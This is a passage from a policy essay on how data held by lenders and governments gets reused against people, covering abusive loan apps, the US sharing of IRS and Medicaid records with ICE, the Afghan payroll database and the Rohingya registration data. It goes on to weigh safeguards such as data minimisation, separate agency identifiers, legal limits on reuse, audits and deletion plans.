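Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of borrowers who suffer this, and the best evidence concerns the apps. Akanji and colleagues collected 435 Android loan apps from Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines, 342 of them approved by regulators. They used AI models to turn each country's rules into a list of phone permissions that loan apps may not request, searched the apps' code for those permissions, and ran suspicious apps to see what data they sent. Of the approved apps, 141 broke national rules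 and 147 broke Google's. In the full sample, 37 apps sent sensitive data as soon as the user opened them, before any registration.

These figures measure the ability to harass rather than actual harassment, since a lender may copy a contact list and never use it. But the national count is probably too low, because Indonesia allows any data collection with consent, so its apps could not fail that test.

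Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* reports that descriptive studies found rising debt stress, overcharging and predatory collection. Trials of digital loans could easily have missed these harms. If collectors harass 1 percent of borrowers, a trial with 800 borrowers would include about eight victims, too few to noticeably change the average outcome.

### Enforcement against loan apps

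Kenya has required digital lenders to hold a central bank licence since 2022, and its rules forbid shaming borrowers through their contacts. In 2023 the data protection commissioner fined the lender Whitepath 5 million shillings (about $37,000). Mulla Pride, which ran the KeCredit and Faircash apps, had to pay almost 3 million shillings over threatening messages and calls. However, Kenya's public register lists companies but not their apps, so a borrower cannot easily check whether an app belongs to a licensed lender.

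Nigeria's technology agency fined the company behind Sokoloan 10 million naira in 2021. Regulations issued in 2025 allow the competition and consumer commission to fine a lender 100 million naira or 1 percent of its turnover. The commission gave lenders until January 2026 to comply. It also publishes lists of the apps it has approved, put on a watchlist or removed.

India's central bank bans loan apps from reading contact lists, and since June 2025 it has required lenders to report their apps for a public list. Google gave Indian loan apps until 28 January 2026 to appear on that list or be removed from its app store.

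Google's own rules for loan apps apply across borders. Google barred these apps from reading users' contacts and photos from 31 May 2023, having already removed hundreds of them in Kenya and more than 2,000 in India, according to Finextra's *Google bans personal loan apps from accessing user contacts*. Its policy now bans eight permissions. Yet after Akanji and colleagues reported their findings, Google removed another 93 apps with over 300 million installations between them. An Android app has to declare the permissions it wants in a file that Google receives with the app, so an automatic check at upload could have caught most of the 93.

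Techpoint Africa's *Google's personal loans policy could hurt financial inclusion gains* (2023) raises the opposite concern. But lenders can score borrowers without contact lists. The South American phone score used the telecom's own call logs and ignored who the contacts were. Lenders do need more than basic identifiers, such as a phone number and an ID, which Akanji and colleagues say are enough for legitimate lending. Google's rule also cannot cover apps that people download from lenders' websites or links on social media, so regulators still have to pursue the companies.

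### When a government changes what records are for

In 2025 the US government began to use tax and health insurance records to find immigrants for deportation. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, requested the records. Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, using a number that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives to people who cannot get a Social Security number. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, holds records on some of them because it pays hospitals for their emergency treatment and childbirth.

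| Date | Records | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | Medicaid | Stopped the sharing because the agencies had not justified dropping their old policies |
| 21 November 2025 | Tax | Ordered the IRS to share only in strict compliance with the tax code |
| 29 December 2025 | Medicaid | Allowed sharing of basic details of people unlawfully in the country, and nothing else |
| 5 February 2026 | Tax | Barred ICE from using the addresses it had already received |
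| 24 February 2026 | Tax | Refused to block the agreement between the IRS and ICE itself |
| Late May 2026 | Medicaid | Paused the sharing after officials admitted exceeding the December order |
| 3 September 2026 | Medicaid | Barred ICE from data on people with valid visas |
| 8 September 2026 | Tax | Upheld the November order on appeal |

Congress restricted the sharing of tax records after the Watergate scandal (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). In a criminal case unrelated to tax, the IRS may give a taxpayer's address to an official who is "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, and the request must include the taxpayer's name and address.

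ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), one ICE employee received them all. The IRS matched about 90 percent by name and taxpayer number. It did not compare the addresses and required only a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, so it accepted some entries that read "Unknown Address".

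The February and September rulings differ because they judged different things. In February, the D.C. Circuit's *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026) considered the agreement as written and found that the tax code probably allows the IRS to give addresses to investigators who submit a proper request. In September, another panel considered what the IRS had done and found that it had probably broken the law by not requiring an address and not limiting who received the data. The judges called the complaint that the ruling hampered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court", FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports.

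The government has also appealed the order of 5 February. At the October hearing, judges suggested that the government's argument could let it target nearly anyone's private tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

Medicaid records had weaker protection. For 12 years, ICE had a policy of not using them for immigration enforcement, and the agency that runs Medicaid had long used patients' information only for its health programmes. In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria stopped the records being shared for immigration enforcement, objecting that the agencies had abandoned their policies without a reasoned decision. Fox News reported that he saw nothing "categorically unlawful" in the sharing itself.

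So the agencies wrote down their reasons. In its memo, ICE gave "little to no weight" to the interests of unlawfully present people who had relied on the old policy. In December, in *California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Chhabria called the documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted them for basic details. Under an immigration statute, agencies' information on the identity and location of foreigners "shall be made available" on request. The agencies overcame a 12-year-old promise in under five months by producing better paperwork.

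Supporters of the sharing can argue that an elected government may change policy, and that one department should be able to use an address that another already holds. Congress did write that statute. The argument is weaker for people who gave their address to get medical care under the old policy, because they can't take it back.

The sharing also covered people whom no court had included. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* that in January health officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including immigrants living in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. ICE passed the improperly shared data to Palantir, a data analytics company whose ELITE app shows agents the addresses of people they may deport. In July officials admitted that they had sent the file of millions again by mistake.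 ICE deleted it, searched more widely a day later, and found that half a dozen users still had copies from January.

### Databases that changed hands

The United States paid for the Afghan payroll system for soldiers and police to stop commanders from collecting salaries for "ghost soldiers" who did not exist. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2021 that the system held about half a million records with at least 40 fields each. The fields included the names of a recruit's father, uncles and grandfathers, and of two tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit. A person familiar with the system knew of no policy for deleting any of the data, even if the Taliban took over.

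The Taliban captured Kabul on 15 August 2021. Early reports focused on handheld devices that American forces had used to scan irises, fingerprints and faces. Those devices gave only limited access to data on remote servers, so the Afghan government's databases were probably the greater danger.

That November, Human Rights Watch reported that the Taliban had killed or forcibly disappeared more than 100 former members of the security forces, and had identified some targets from ordinary employment records left by the old government. There is less evidence that they used biometrics to find people. A former commander told the organisation that the Taliban had scanned his irises and taken his fingerprints in detention, but nobody has established how many victims they found through biometrics.

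More than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority from Myanmar, fled that country's army to Bangladesh from August 2017. The UN refugee agency and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered them there. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names to Myanmar, with photographs and thumbprints, so that Myanmar could decide whom to let back.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. All but one said staff had told them to register to get aid and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. The receipt had a box for agreeing to the data sharing, but it was in English, which few of them could read. The refugee agency replied that staff had asked families separately for permission to share their data and had explained that aid did not depend on the answer.

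Twenty-four interviews are too few to establish what staff told hundreds of thousands of people. The agency could help settle the question by publishing how many families refused. Sharing the data had a legitimate purpose, since refugees who want to go home need Myanmar to accept that they lived there. But families that wanted to return could have agreed to the sharing later, when return was a real prospect.

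### The price of staying out of the records

A supporter of these schemes can fairly say that such cases are rare and that critics neglect the people harmed every day by missing records. Most tax returns, loan files and farm registers never hurt anyone. In Togo, some poor people received money during a lockdown because of their phone records, and in Andhra Pradesh three brothers lost access to farm schemes because a clerk left out their names. The Rohingya also suffered from missing papers long before 2021. Myanmar had denied most of them citizenship, which made it easier to treat them as foreigners.

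This is a strong argument for having records, but not for keeping every kind of record forever. An average also hides differences in risk between people. Suppose being in a register is worth $60 a year to someone who would lose $10,000 if the records were misused. Registration is worthwhile if the yearly chance of misuse is below 60 / 10,000, or 0.6 percent. For a farmer who risks only a $100 fine, it is worthwhile up to a 60 percent chance. For an Afghan policeman, no plausible value of being paid on time would outweigh the loss. Misuse also reaches everyone on the list at once. A designer should therefore estimate the risk for the group that a hostile official would look for first.

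Fear of misuse also does harm, even when no misuse occurs. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, warns that sharing Medicaid data may deter people from seeking care. An earlier programme, Secure Communities, provides good evidence of such an effect. From 2008 it sent the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested to the immigration authorities. *Fear and the Safety Net*, by Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang, compared counties that the programme reached at different times. It found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to take up food stamps and health insurance, even though they could not be deported. In a 2018 survey by the Urban Institute, about one in seven adults in immigrant families said they or a relative had avoided a public benefit for fear of harming a future application for permanent residence.

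Six in seven did not report this, so fear doesn't drive everyone away from a programme. These studies also don't separate fear of the records from fear of arrest in general. Comparable measurements for farm registers or phone loans are hard to find. Where the law bars police and tax officials from the data, an operator could produce one by telling a random half of the people it invites about the ban, then comparing how many in each half sign up.

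Courts may require proof of harm before they act. In September 2026 a New York judge refused to block a plan to share aid recipients' data with other agencies because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. By the time people can show harm, the other agencies already have the data, so most protections have to be in place before it is shared.

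### What each safeguard would have stopped

| Safeguard | Abusive loan apps | US tax and Medicaid records | Afghan payroll | Rohingya register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect less | Yes, with no contact list to copy | Hardly, since both programmes need addresses | Would have spared relatives and elders | Would have kept back thumbprints |
| Score on the phone | Yes, if only the score leaves it | No | No | No |
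| Separate databases | No | Would have blocked most tax matches | Would have limited what one capture revealed | No, since Bangladesh was a partner |
| Expiry dates | In part, for people who had repaid | In part, for old patients | Would have spared people who had left | No |
| Legal bar on reuse | Only where somebody enforces it | Worked late for tax, hardly for Medicaid | No | Yes, if Bangladesh had agreed and complied |
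| Independent audit | Yes, before approval | Would have caught faulty requests early | No | Would have exposed the English-only form |
| Deletion plan | In part, when a lender closes | In part, though copies survived | Yes, if staff had acted in time | No |

No single safeguard covers every case, and the ones that work against a bad lender do little against a hostile state.

### Collect less, and score on the phone

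The simplest protection is to leave a field off the form. For each field, the designer should ask which decision would change if the answer were different. Fingerprints and a bank account were enough for the Afghan payroll to show that a soldier existed and drew one salary. The names of uncles and elders may have helped to vet recruits, but they were unnecessary for payroll. A ministry can also keep a conclusion instead of the evidence. If a subsidy goes to farms under two hectares, the payment office needs a record of whether the farm qualifies and a date, not the plot map.

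A lender can go further and compute the score on the phone. The app downloads the model, runs it on the phone's records, and sends back only the score, so the collectors have no contact list to use.

Calculating the score on the borrower's phone has drawbacks. A technically skilled borrower can alter the app and send a false score, so the lender needs a way to verify that the software is genuine. Anyone can study a model on their own phone, and in the Nairobi experiment an ordinary scoring rule became less accurate when people knew it. The lender also needs some full records to retrain the model, which it could get from a small group of paid volunteers. Basic phones cannot run the app at all. Google's ban on permission to read contacts applies even if the contacts stay on the phone, so the score has to use other data.

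### Keep databases apart, and let records expire

The IRS could match so many people because ICE had the same numbers for them. A government can avoid this by giving each person a different number in each agency:

agency number = H(K, national number)

H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and K is a secret key that differs for each agency. A farmer might be 4471 to the agriculture ministry and 9026 to the tax office, and neither could find the farmer in the other's files by number. The key is essential because there are only 10¹² possible 12-digit national numbers, and a computer testing a billion a second could try them all in 17 minutes. Austria uses a system of this kind.

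Even when agencies use separate ID numbers, names and birth dates can link two files, though less reliably. A government can also order whoever holds the keys to join the files, but a court can review that order. AgriStack links land, crop and farmer records because banks and welfare schemes use them together. It makes sense to keep those records linked within the farm system and to use separate numbers for police, tax and immigration.

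The system can also limit each official to one record at a time and, say, 50 look-ups a day. At that rate, ICE's single recipient would have needed 70 years to request 1.28 million addresses.

Deleting records after a set time leaves fewer for a hostile party to obtain. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that such a party gets the database. If a lender keeps a one-time borrower's file for 20 years, the borrower faces about an 18 percent chance of exposure (1 − 0.99²⁰). If the lender deletes the file after two years, the chance is about 2 percent. Deletion also removes evidence that a reliable borrower may want, which is another reason to give borrowers their own copy.

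Deleting every copy is difficult, as ICE discovered. One remedy is to encrypt each person's record with its own key, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in old backups. This doesn't protect readable files that somebody has already exported. Officials said they had shared the Medicaid data with Palantir over a Microsoft Teams chat and later deleted it from the chat, but somebody could have saved a copy before then. Systems should therefore prevent ordinary users from exporting records in bulk.

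### Put the bar on reuse into law, and audit it

The American cases show that limits on the use of records are stronger in statute than in agency policy. Medicaid's protection rested largely on agency policy, which the agencies could replace. The tax code set conditions that the IRS could not waive, but it took a lawsuit to enforce them, and by then the IRS had shared 47,289 addresses. For a scheme's purpose limit to survive a change of government, a statute needs to name the forbidden uses and override general laws on information sharing. Otherwise a clause in one of those laws, such as "shall be made available", will defeat the limit. The statute should also let people sue. American taxpayers can claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure of their tax information, and the appeals court reminded IRS staff in September that wilful disclosure can be a crime.

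A legislature can still repeal its own limits on how records are used. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of the US census, and historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. A law can at least require public notice, perhaps six months, before any new use begins, and let people have their records erased in the meantime. That would help people in a voluntary scheme, but not taxpayers, whose records are compulsory.

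Audits work best before an agency shares the data. The IRS estimates that fewer than 5 percent of the people whose addresses it disclosed had potentially incomplete addresses in ICE's file. If the share was 4 percent, an auditor who checked 100 random matches would have had a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one such address, and could have stopped the release. In the Medicaid case, the judge paused the sharing in late May, more than four months after ICE received the file on millions of people.

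AI has made it faster to audit lending apps. Akanji and colleagues report that security experts needed several hours to turn one country's lending rules into a list of banned phone permissions, while AI models took under two minutes, after which an expert checked the list. A regulator could check every app against such a list before approving it and again after each update. The auditor should not depend on the custodian for its budget, and should have the power to suspend access.

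### Plan the deletion before collecting anything

A deletion plan names the events that trigger it and the people who carry it out, and covers every copy on the custodian's list. The end of the scheme, a coup or an invasion should trigger deletion. An ordinary election should not, because the next government will need the records to pay the same farmers. The Taliban took most of Afghanistan's provincial capitals in about ten days, so an emergency plan must work within hours, which in practice means destroying the encryption keys.

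Deletion can hurt people too. An Afghan policeman's file was also his proof of service, and a refugee's registration may one day support a claim to land. The operator should give people signed copies of their records early on, and may keep an encrypted backup abroad. Estonia has stored copies of important state databases in Luxembourg, under Estonian control, in case it loses the use of its territory. Corrupt officials might also use the deletion plan to erase evidence of theft, so starting it should require two keyholders from different institutions.

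Sharing agreements need the same terms, because an operator cannot delete a partner's copy. Once Bangladesh held the Rohingya data, the refugee agency could only ask it to show restraint. Operators should also rehearse deletion. Once a year, an operator can order the deletion of records for some of the invented people used to reveal leaks, then have an outsider search every agency's and contractor's records for their names.
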